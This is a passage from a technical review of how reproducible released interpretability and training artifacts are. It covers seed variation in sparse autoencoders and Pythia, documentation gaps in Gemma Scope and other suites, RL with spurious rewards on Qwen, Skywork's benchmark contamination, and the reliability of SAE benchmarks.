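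A classifier using all six statistics correctly ranked a stable latent against an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using activity alone. The same classifier was right 82% of the time on Pythia 410M and 77% on GPT-2, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. They also excluded latents that recurred in only some of the runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict. They tested only TopK SAEs on small models, so applying the method to Gemma Scope would be extrapolation.

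Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training text in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues think this probably made the SAEs easier to match. An outside group that used the same recipe but a different data order might therefore find less overlap than these studies did.

### Repeated runs of whole language models

Language models also vary with the seed, often more on narrow measures than on broad ones. The 25 MultiBERTs identified whom a pronoun refers to with similar accuracy (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but their gender bias scores on the same test differed widely.

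Sellam and colleagues used the 25 models to test a way of reducing that bias. They trained each one for another 50,000 steps on text with masculine and feminine pronouns randomly swapped, an approach similar to EleutherAI's later experiment with Pythia. If they had tested only one BERT model and its bias score had fallen from 0.35 to 0.25, they couldn't have said whether the method would work on another. With 25, they could compare bias before and after the extra training in each model. Bias fell for most seeds, and the average went from 0.42 to 0.26.

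They also published the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for deciding how far to trust such a difference. A program draws 25 seeds at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws the test items in the same way, recalculates the result, and repeats the whole procedure a thousand times. The spread of the results reflects chance variation in both the seeds and the test items.

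A finding can depend on the choice of test items as well as the training seeds, and more seeds can't make up for a small test. Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 models from scratch on the altered text, and these had slightly less bias than the models that had seen it only at the end (0.19 against 0.26). The difference looked convincing when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005), but the p-value rose to 0.13 when they also resampled the test's 60 occupations.

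EleutherAI repeated Pythia's training with different seeds, as Sellam and colleagues had done for BERT. The resulting release, PolyPythias, covers model sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds per size (including the original runs) and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was packed into batches.

Most of what the team measured was stable across runs. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through similar phases of learning at similar steps. But their answers to individual questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right, so a study of why one model fails on particular questions may not apply to a model from another run.

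Two of the ten runs at 410M had spikes in training loss and ended with much worse performance than the others. If EleutherAI had trained only one 410M model, with a seed picked at random from these ten, it would have had a one-in-five chance of publishing an outlier, and users would have had no other run to compare it with. Statistics of the weights distinguished the two runs long before their accuracy fell. However, the team could predict final performance reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation. Because of the cost, the team did not repeat the training of models larger than 410M, so the frequency of such runs among the larger Pythia models is unknown.

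### Results that depend on one model family

Extra seeds don't help when a result depends on something that every run has in common, such as the pretraining of the model under study. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an example in reinforcement learning for mathematics, where a program normally rewards the model when its answer matches the known solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and with several worse ones. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

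| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards mostly failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, whose scores stayed flat or fell. Shao and colleagues also tried two methods published by other groups, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed to help the others. Many papers reported tests mainly or only on Qwen models, so their results could confirm one another without showing that the methods worked on other models.

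Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised this share above 90%. In the paper's later version, they suggest that limiting the size of each training update favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the reward is random.

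The switch to code can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a model that used code every time would have scored 60.9%, a rise of 11.5 points.

A competing explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the finding that random and wrong rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5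 points.

Memorised test questions can't explain every case either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that flawed rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never reasoned in code. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that the rewards could reinforce by accident.

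In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used published OLMo 2 checkpoints to look for when in training random rewards begin to work. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model couldn't have memorised, random rewards did little for checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining. Large gains appeared in some runs once the model entered mid-training, a later stage with more selective and task-focused text. The effect is therefore unlikely to be unique to Qwen. It seems to depend on what a model has already learned, but researchers still disagree about how.

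Results in these experiments also varied a great deal from run to run. In one set of 16 runs, Mao and colleagues trained an early mid-training checkpoint with random rewards on answers that an earlier checkpoint had written. The best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. If a group had published only the best run's weights, other researchers could have reproduced the 80.0% score but would not have seen that the training rarely produces it.

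### Publishing several seeds

If developers publish versions of an artifact trained with different seeds, users can partly check whether a finding holds across training runs without retraining anything. Someone who finds an interesting latent in one SAE can look for it in the others and, if it is missing, check whether a group of latents there covers the same directions. This tests only the effect of the seed. The versions share code and data, so a bug or a gap in the training text will probably affect all of them. Users also still need a second model family to support claims about language models in general.

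McDougall and colleagues took a limited step in this direction with Gemma Scope 2. For each size of Gemma 3, they trained extra seeds of the SAEs and transcoders at four selected layers, and of the crosscoders that span those layers. For the two smallest models, they also trained extra seeds of the cross-layer transcoders. The extra seeds of each type cover only one combination of width and sparsity (L0). The residual-stream SAEs at the four layers come in four widths and three sparsity levels, so a user who picks one of the other eleven combinations has no second seed to compare it with. The SAEs and single-layer transcoders that cover every layer have no extra seeds, so somebody who traces a circuit through all of Gemma 3 27B can't test it on a second published set.

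The technical paper doesn't compare the seeds, so users will have to. Comparing the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders takes care, because McDougall and colleagues started these from single-layer artifacts they had already trained. If the extra seeds began from the same artifacts, they could agree for that reason alone. Each chat model's SAE likewise began as a copy of the base model's SAE, so a latent that appears in both has survived further training but hasn't been found twice independently.

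Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that repeated runs can also be combined into one better artifact. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A developer could publish such an SAE as a single file of the usual size, with each latent's recurrence rate, but would still have to train all the SAEs in the pool.

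## What must be documented for a released artifact to be used correctly?

Everyone who downloads a file of weights gets the same numbers, but they still have to choose what text to run through the language model, where in the model to read the activations, and how to score the result. If the release doesn't specify these choices, two careful people can get different results from the same artifact.

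### Two measurements of the same GPT-2 autoencoders

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Another researcher loaded the weights and measured much worse performance than Bloom had reported. The two worked through the possible causes in public.

Bloom thought it about 80% likely that a simple bug explained the gap. One possible cause was the input site, because Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, not after it. But the other researcher had already checked that two software libraries returned the same activations. Another possible cause was the test text, so the researcher repeated the test on OpenWebText, which Bloom had used for training. GPT-2 small's ordinary loss is about 3.3. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, the loss was still 6.45 at layer 1 and 4.38 at layer 7.

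The researcher then proposed a swap, in which Bloom would test SAEs the researcher had trained. If Bloom's code gave these SAEs much better scores than the researcher had found, Bloom and the researcher were measuring performance differently. Much worse scores would suggest an error in moving weights between the two codebases.

Bloom got very bad scores at first and blamed the decoder bias. Some SAE code subtracts this bias from the activation vector before encoding, and some doesn't, so a file made for one convention fails under the other. Adding the bias back seemed to fix the problem. But the researcher's code already subtracted the bias, and the correction helped only some SAEs when Bloom tried it on the whole set, so Bloom withdrew the explanation.

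A third researcher, Logan Riggs, traced the discrepancy to the length of the test texts. Bloom had used sequences of 128 tokens, while the other researcher had used texts of any length. Cutting the texts to 128 tokens reproduced Bloom's results. Beyond 128 tokens, the SAEs performed markedly worse.

The likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position in the text, and an SAE trained on 128 positions wasn't trained on activations from position 129. The other researcher's SAEs, trained on a Pythia model's activations on short texts, didn't deteriorate this way. Pythia represents position without adding such vectors to the residual stream. Neither researcher tested this explanation, but both thought it plausible.

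The two researchers had also computed the reconstruction error differently, because only Bloom divided it by the variance of the activations. Both had averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector instead of summing it, which makes the error look small. For GPT-2 small's 768-entry vectors, a summed error of 76.8 becomes 0.1.

They also disagreed about how many latents ever became active. Bloom pointed out that a sample of 8,192 tokens was far too small to tell. A latent that activates on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never activating in a sample of that size, so it could look dead.

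Both sets of loss measurements were correct for the texts used. If the release had included a sentence giving the training length and the loss on longer texts, three people would not have needed to investigate.

### An L0 that did not match the file name

Gemma Scope's folder names include each SAE's average L0, the number of latents active per token. The user ShayanShamsi posted a question on Hugging Face, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, after loading an SAE labelled with an L0 of 68 and finding about 100 active latents on most tokens. The SAE came from the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but ShayanShamsi was running the chat version.

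Google replied that this was expected because activation vectors in the chat version are generally longer, so more latents pass their thresholds. An experiment by Lieberum and colleagues supports this explanation. When they rescaled the chat model's activations to the base model's average length, the L0 of individual SAEs tended to fall. But rescaling made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse, so they had no reason to recommend it.

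The first token also raised the average count in the question, from 105 active latents across the other 82 tokens to 167 across all 83. It had 5,245 active latents, almost a third of the dictionary, and was probably the special marker that opens every text, which Google left out of both training and evaluation. ShayanShamsi counted only activations above 1, but a latent is active whenever its value is above 0, so the higher threshold can only have made the count too low.

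The label "68" in the folder name was accurate for the base model on text like its training data, with special tokens excluded. A user who sees only the folder name can't know that these conditions apply.

### The seed that Gemma Scope's report left out

Lieberum and colleagues describe how they initialized their SAEs, but they don't give the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection used the same seed. They pointed out that this probably affected a study already published by another group.

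Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) asked in *Mechanistic Permutability* whether the same latents appear in successive layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for each layer. They first rescaled each latent's weights by its threshold, which doesn't change the SAE's output but makes the weights reflect the size of the activations at that layer. They then paired the latents of different layers to minimize the total squared difference between their weights.

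A language model then compared the published descriptions of the paired latents. From layer 10 onwards, many pairs had similar descriptions, and the similarity faded gradually over about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues also used the pairing to skip a layer. They computed the latents at one layer, reordered them to match the next layer's SAE, and used that SAE's decoder to predict the next layer's activations. In the later layers, this raised the loss of the model being studied only a little.

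Some of the matches across layers may come from the shared seed rather than from Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues started each decoder with random directions and copied them into the encoder, so SAEs with the same shape and seed presumably began with the same directions at every layer. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Two SAEs that start alike and train on similar activations are likely to end up more alike than two with different seeds, which can learn many different latents even at the same layer.

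Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which each latent stayed near its starting direction. Latent 500 at one layer would then tend to match latent 500 at the next, but when Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by number as a control, the differences were large. The control doesn't remove the concern, because the common start could still have steered training towards similar sets of directions in a different order.

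Measuring the effect would require matching SAEs from nearby layers twice, once with a shared seed and once with different seeds. Gemma Scope 2 may allow a version of this test without new training, but only between the four layers that have SAEs trained with extra seeds.

The study also ran into differences in sparsity, which Gemma Scope did document. Its matches were poor in the early layers, where the SAEs featured on Neuronpedia have very uneven sparsity. Their L0 is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, and 125 at layer 4, while most later ones are between 70 and 83. When the group picked SAEs with more similar L0s, the predictions improved significantly. They could spot this problem and test a remedy because the file names included the sparsity, but they had no such way to notice the shared seed.

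### What users need to know

To run an SAE, a user needs to know exactly which activations it takes as input, and "attention output" or "layer 12" is too vague. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take the heads' outputs before the attention sublayer's last linear step, while its MLP SAEs take the MLP sublayer's output after a normalisation step. The transcoders also require a modified language model, because Google trained them on a version of Gemma 2 in which some normalisation weights had been merged into the next layer's weights. Loading the language model in the ordinary way gives the transcoder the wrong input, so Lieberum and colleagues printed the loading code with the necessary options.

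The release must also document whether users should rescale the activations or subtract a bias. Gemma Scope builds both steps into the published weights, so a program that subtracts the decoder bias again will get wrong results. The documentation should also cover how to handle special tokens. A one-line rule such as "skip the opening marker" would have removed the oddest number from ShayanShamsi's count.

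Context length affects evaluation results even when an SAE doesn't fail as badly as Bloom's did. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens of a text. It levels off after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs and more slowly for residual-stream SAEs. The same SAE therefore looks better when its error is averaged over short texts than over the 1,024-token sequences Google used.

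Reward models also need documented input requirements. Skywork advises users of Skywork-Reward-V2 to keep inputs within 16,384 tokens, the maximum length used in training, and to leave out system prompts (general instructions placed before a conversation). Without such guidance, two groups could format their conversations differently and get different rewards from the same model for the same answers.

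The software version matters because programs can interpret the same file differently. Fudan NLP, which hosts Llama Scope, describes the suite as TopK SAEs, but Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* page lists one of them as JumpReLU. Both are correct, because He and colleagues trained the SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. But someone who writes their own loading code from Fudan NLP's description would keep a fixed number of latents on every token, which the converted SAE doesn't do. Fudan NLP's page reduces this risk by linking to a specific version of SAELens, a library for loading published SAEs.

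Numerical precision mattered less for Gemma Scope. Google trained the SAEs with 32-bit numbers, but running both the SAE and the language model with 16-bit numbers made a negligible difference. Documenting this is useful too, because users then know they can safely use the lower precision to save memory.

Some information isn't needed to run the artifact but affects what people can conclude from it. The training text affects which concepts an SAE could have learned, and the seed affects whether two artifacts count as independent evidence. A list of known defects lets readers judge papers that have already used the release.

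### What five releases provide

All five releases below include the weights. The table lists the main additional material their makers provide on the release pages and in the accompanying papers.

| Release | Configuration and loading | For training it again | Metrics and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Loading tutorial; L0 in folder names | Settings in the technical report; training tutorial in two programming frameworks; training text not published | Scores with test conditions in the report; no list of known defects on the landing page |
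| Llama Scope | Configuration files stored beside the weights | Training code; public training text | Scores in the paper, including tests on longer texts and fine-tuned models |
| Qwen-Scope | Width, number of active latents and layers on the model page | In-house training text | Model page refers readers to the technical report |
| Pythia | Code for loading any of 154 checkpoints | Training code, configuration files, tokenised text and a script that restores its order | Comparisons with similar models; list of changes since an early release |
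| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Example code; length limit; advice on system prompts | Preference pairs not public when Wang criticised the models in 2025 | Scores on seven benchmarks; warning about the experimental 8B version |

Pythia comes closest to providing everything needed for a new run. According to the project instructions copied by Ecosyste.ms, the project provides the configuration files and a script that feeds the tokenised text to the model as during training. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* page adds the optimizer state and configuration file for that model.

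Among the SAE suites, Llama Scope is the easiest to retrain because its code and training text are both public. Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-32x* page shows a file of training settings and a file describing the language model, stored next to an SAE's weights. A program can read these files, whereas settings in a technical report have to be copied by hand. The Gemma Scope landing page offers Mishax, the tool the team used to read activations inside Gemma 2, and a tutorial on training JumpReLU SAEs. These help people train SAEs of the same kind, but people can't repeat Google's runs without the original training text.

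The *Qwen-Scope* model page gives the input site only as "Residual stream". A user can't tell whether the SAE for layer 5 reads the stream before or after that layer, which was one of the first things Bloom suspected. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page in the SAELens documentation gives the site as after the layer. Users of other software may have to guess, and a wrong guess would shift every SAE by one layer. The mistake could go unnoticed, because the vectors before and after a layer are so similar that the SAEs might still work tolerably.

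Warnings about defects are the least consistent part of the documentation. On its model page, Skywork advises against using the experimental 8B version in products. The page for an earlier Skywork model opens with a notice that the company had removed 4,957 contaminated training pairs. Gemma Scope's landing page would be a good place to mention the shared seed, which can mislead anyone who compares the SAEs, though it isn't a defect in them.

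### Model cards and their mistakes

Developers usually put this information in a model card, the description shown with an artifact on Hugging Face. For large suites, they often copy the card from one model to the next, which can introduce errors. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* card covers SAEs for the 4B chat model of Gemma 3, but its example describes one folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model. The sample code in EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* card loads the 70M model with seed 3.

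The Pythia mistake is probably the more dangerous of the two, because the code runs normally and loads a working model of the wrong size from the wrong run. Anyone who followed the Google example literally would get an error, since an SAE for the 4B model can't accept the 270M model's shorter activation vectors.

Hugging Face can automatically check only the form of a card. It displays a missing-metadata warning on the card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B, but the short text below it gives the architecture, width, number of active latents, training text, approximate token count and several scores. A completeness check that counted only filled-in metadata fields would give this card almost no credit, and it would also miss both copying errors.

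Some smaller releases document what they leave out, and larger ones could do the same. The card for *REINS-SAE*, a set of SAEs for a 2026 paper on steering models to refuse requests, states that the release contains only weights, not the training text or evaluation data. Readers can therefore see at once what they can't repeat with the download.

A built-in test is also useful. In *qwen3-0.6b-SAE*, the Hugging Face user juiceb0xc0de provides a few lines of code that count the active latents and a comment giving the expected average, about 50. A user who gets 500 knows that something is wrong. But users have to supply their own activations, so a different result could come from their text or from taking activations at the wrong site in the model. A better test would include a short fixed text, its exact tokens, and the expected L0, reconstruction error and language model loss. Users could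 then check most of the loading steps in a few minutes. A second text of 1,000 tokens would have exposed the problem with Bloom's SAEs immediately.

### How reliable are the published scores?

Even a carefully documented score may not help users much in judging which SAE is better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests, which Chanin had helped create.

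For the first check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Since the SAE stayed the same, any variation was noise from the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

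| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automatic descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two evaluations switch off latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are switched off. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class, such as one profession, damages only the probe for that class. With 50 latents off, an SAE's score on this test would have to almost double for a single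 comparison to reliably detect the improvement.

Both evaluations also failed in other ways. Chanin trained four very different SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both evaluations fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Scores on spurious correlation removal also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

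Chanin then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions to measure how well each SAE had recovered them, comparing 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one made from the true directions. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal, and the score for targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the directions. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

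Probing did much better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But good SAEs soon reach the top of the scale. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs identified single directions with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The version based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable evaluation overall.

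Most papers on SAE training compare small design changes, which are harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 metrics. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and two came from the 113-dataset probing test. On several of the other 27 metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A developer who trained each variant once and published the best one could easily have chosen a variant that scored best only because of its seed.

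These comparisons used a single language model, Gemma 2 2B, and artificial data can't reproduce everything about real activations. The repeated-scoring test also covered three SAEs from other model families, where the noise followed a similar pattern.

Reconstruction scores, such as those Google published for Gemma Scope, are steadier than the alternatives, but Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests showed that they can be high even when an SAE misses most of the true directions. Developers who publish other scores should give the benchmark version, its settings and the spread over several evaluation seeds. Without the spread, a user choosing between two published SAEs can't tell whether a gap of 0.03 is a real difference or noise.

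## What happens when a published suite turns out to be defective?

A developer can fix an unclear model card by editing the page, but fixing a fault in the weights usually requires retraining. Meanwhile, people who downloaded the old files keep using them, and papers based on those files stay in circulation. The damage depends on the kind of fault and on whether users hear about it.

### A suite trained twice

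The Pythia models that most researchers use today are a second attempt. EleutherAI had already released a full suite when it decided that some training settings differed between model sizes for no good reason. In April 2023 it replaced that suite with a newly trained one. EleutherAI lists the changes on the model card:

| Setting | First version | Retrained suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training step | 4 million for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models, 2 million for the rest | 2 million for all |
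| Checkpoints | Every 1,000 steps | Also step 0 and ten steps from 1 to 512 |
| Attention code | Ordinary | Flash Attention, a faster way to do the same calculation |
| Learning rate at the end of training | A tenth of its peak for models up to 2.8B, zero for 6.9B and 12B | A tenth of its peak for all |

The differences in batch size and learning rate were the serious faults, because they interfered with comparisons between model sizes, which are Pythia's main purpose. After the same amount of text, the old 1.4B model had received half as many weight updates as the old 1B model. If the 1.4B model learned something later than the 1B model, the cause could have been its size or its larger batches.

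The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it falls along a cosine curve, a common choice, its average over the last 7% of a run is about 0.4% of its peak when it ends at zero, and about 10% when it ends at a tenth of the peak. EleutherAI's pronoun experiment changed the training text in that last stretch. On the first suite, the new text would probably have changed the 6.9B model far less than the 1.4B model, and a reader could easily have attributed the difference to model size.

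The early checkpoints also made new research possible. The first Pythia suite had no checkpoints from the first 2 billion tokens of training. *Learning to Read Out* excluded Olmo 3 because of a similar gap, so it would probably have had to exclude that suite too.

EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions, which is reassuring for studies that used only the old models' overall accuracy. The result is weaker evidence that detailed findings still hold, because even PolyPythias runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions.

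The old Pythia models are still available, though EleutherAI recommends the new ones to anyone starting a project. Other researchers can therefore repeat an analysis from an early Pythia paper on the weights it used, but they may have trouble working out which weights those were. In January 2023, before the retraining, EleutherAI renamed every model after its total parameter count. Pythia-19M became Pythia-70M, and Pythia-13B became Pythia-12B. A paper on "Pythia-125M" almost certainly used the first version, but one on "Pythia-160M" could have used either.

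The retraining didn't remove every fault. Two later studies, described above, indicate that the "deduplicated" 2.8B model trained on the wrong version of the Pile. Users have also reported many smaller problems. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists reports of missing checkpoints for the 6.9B and 12B models, a possible error at step 32,000 of the deduplicated 12B model, and strange output values from the 160M model. The last report was still open in mid-2025. The 16 main models have 2,464 checkpoints, so users are probably the first to examine many of these files closely.

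### Test questions in the training data

Skywork's first reward models had a fault in their training data. The company released them in September 2024, and the 27B model immediately ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in its training data seemed to overlap with prompts in the benchmark.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trace the overlap to Magpie Ultra, one of the public datasets they used. Its makers used a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to generate both the questions and the answers. They gave the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and it generated a question. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. If so, the test questions could have entered Skywork's data without anyone at the company copying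 them, but Liu and colleagues say the root cause remains unclear.

The RewardBench team supplied a script that looks for matching runs of 7 to 13 words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other widely used preference datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts that match the test | Test prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, corrected version (v0.2) | 445 | 460 |
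| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Skywork removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra, published them, and retrained both models. The company calls the new dataset "decontaminated", which slightly overstates the result. Skywork had removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 68% of the affected test prompts still had a match in the remaining data. Liu and colleagues consider these matches probably harmless, because the results were virtually identical when they removed every matching pair and trained again.

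The corrected models scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the originals:

| Part of RewardBench | 8B, first | 8B, retrained | 27B, first | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that scores rose in every category except Chat. That is true of the 8B model, but the 27B model improved on Chat and got worse on Chat Hard.

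They argue that real contamination should have raised the first models' scores, and that the removed pairs may instead have taught preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. The first point is reasonable because the Magpie pairs had their own answers, ranked by a different reward model, so a shared prompt doesn't show which of RewardBench's two answers is correct. The second point is weaker because the retraining also added early stopping, which ends a run when results on held-out data stop improving, and a gain of half a point is small enough to come from a different random seed. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang reports that the 8B model's score on the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench rose from 58.5% to 59.7%, a difference of about two questions.

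The choice of training pairs affected the score much more. After the first release, Liu and colleagues filtered their data again with several language models and added about 20,000 new pairs. The 27B model's score rose to 96.8. They did not release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether it gave better rewards or had only become better at RewardBench.

The correction covered only Skywork's own models. Other groups had already trained reward models on the first version of the data, and several top models on the leaderboard were trained on datasets with the same kind of overlap. *RewardBench 2* later addressed the problem by replacing most of the test prompts with new ones.

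### Flaws fixed for a different language model

Google changed the training method for its next suite, which is for a different language model, rather than retraining Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December that one new technique "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, connects the technique, called Matryoshka training, with a problem known as feature absorption. It also describes a separate penalty that prevents latents from being active too often.

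Absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can lower L0 without hurting reconstruction by adding the S direction to the "snake" latent and leaving the S latent inactive. A researcher who uses the S latent to find words beginning with S will then miss "snake", and the latent's description probably won't mention the exception.

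Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in order and requires the first few to work without the rest. In its basic form, the reconstruction error becomes a sum over several sizes $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. A small first group has no room for a latent for every word. If the S latent is in that group, it has to be active on "snake" as well, because the "snake" latent isn't there to cover for it.

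The drawback is that a group with too few latents tends to mix concepts that often occur together, a problem called feature hedging. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* reports that in artificial tests, absorption and hedging have opposite effects on the encoder, so a training method that reduces one can make the other worse.

The penalty on frequent latents clearly works as intended, and such latents are hard to connect with a single concept. But the practical gain may be modest, because frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rare ones in an automated test by McDougall and colleagues.

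Their technical paper mentions Matryoshka training only in passing and doesn't say whether it helps with feature splitting, where a concept that has one latent in a small SAE splits into several narrower latents in a larger one. Comparing the two suites wouldn't show how much absorption has fallen either, because their language models differ as well as their training methods.

The change of language model also makes it harder to check results from the first suite. Google's documentation still offers the original Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues, to people working with Gemma 2. If they move to the new suite and a finding disappears, they can't tell whether it came from a flaw in the old SAEs or is true only of Gemma 2. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* partly fills this gap with Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but warns that their settings were "not aggressively optimized".

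### A common setting that may be wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some L0 values are incorrect, and that most public SAEs have an L0 that is too low. SAE developers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, trading sparsity against accuracy.

Their argument starts from a small example. Imagine two concepts with directions at right angles and equal strength. On 40% of tokens only the first is present, on another 40% both are, and on the rest neither is. The SAE may use just one latent per token. A latent that points exactly along the first concept gives a perfect reconstruction when that concept is alone, but misses the second concept entirely when both are present. The squared error is then 1, so the average over all tokens is

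$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

A latent that mixes the two directions in the proportion 60 to 40 does a little worse on the first kind of token and much better on the second:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

The wrong latent therefore has less than half the error of the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version of this result for a simplified SAE. If some tokens contain more concepts than the number of latents the SAE may use, even an SAE that starts with all the correct directions can lower its error by moving away from them.

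They then trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE found the directions exactly. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture of directions, but the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE they built from the true directions and restricted to the same L0. A developer comparing the two on the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would have rejected the correct one. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct at 18.

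Concepts that rarely occur together also distort latents. If texts about French poetry seldom mention Harry Potter, the latent for French poetry may include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In real language models nobody knows the true directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain a little of the same concept, their decoder vectors $d_i$ become more alike. For an SAE with $M$ latents, they measured

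$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

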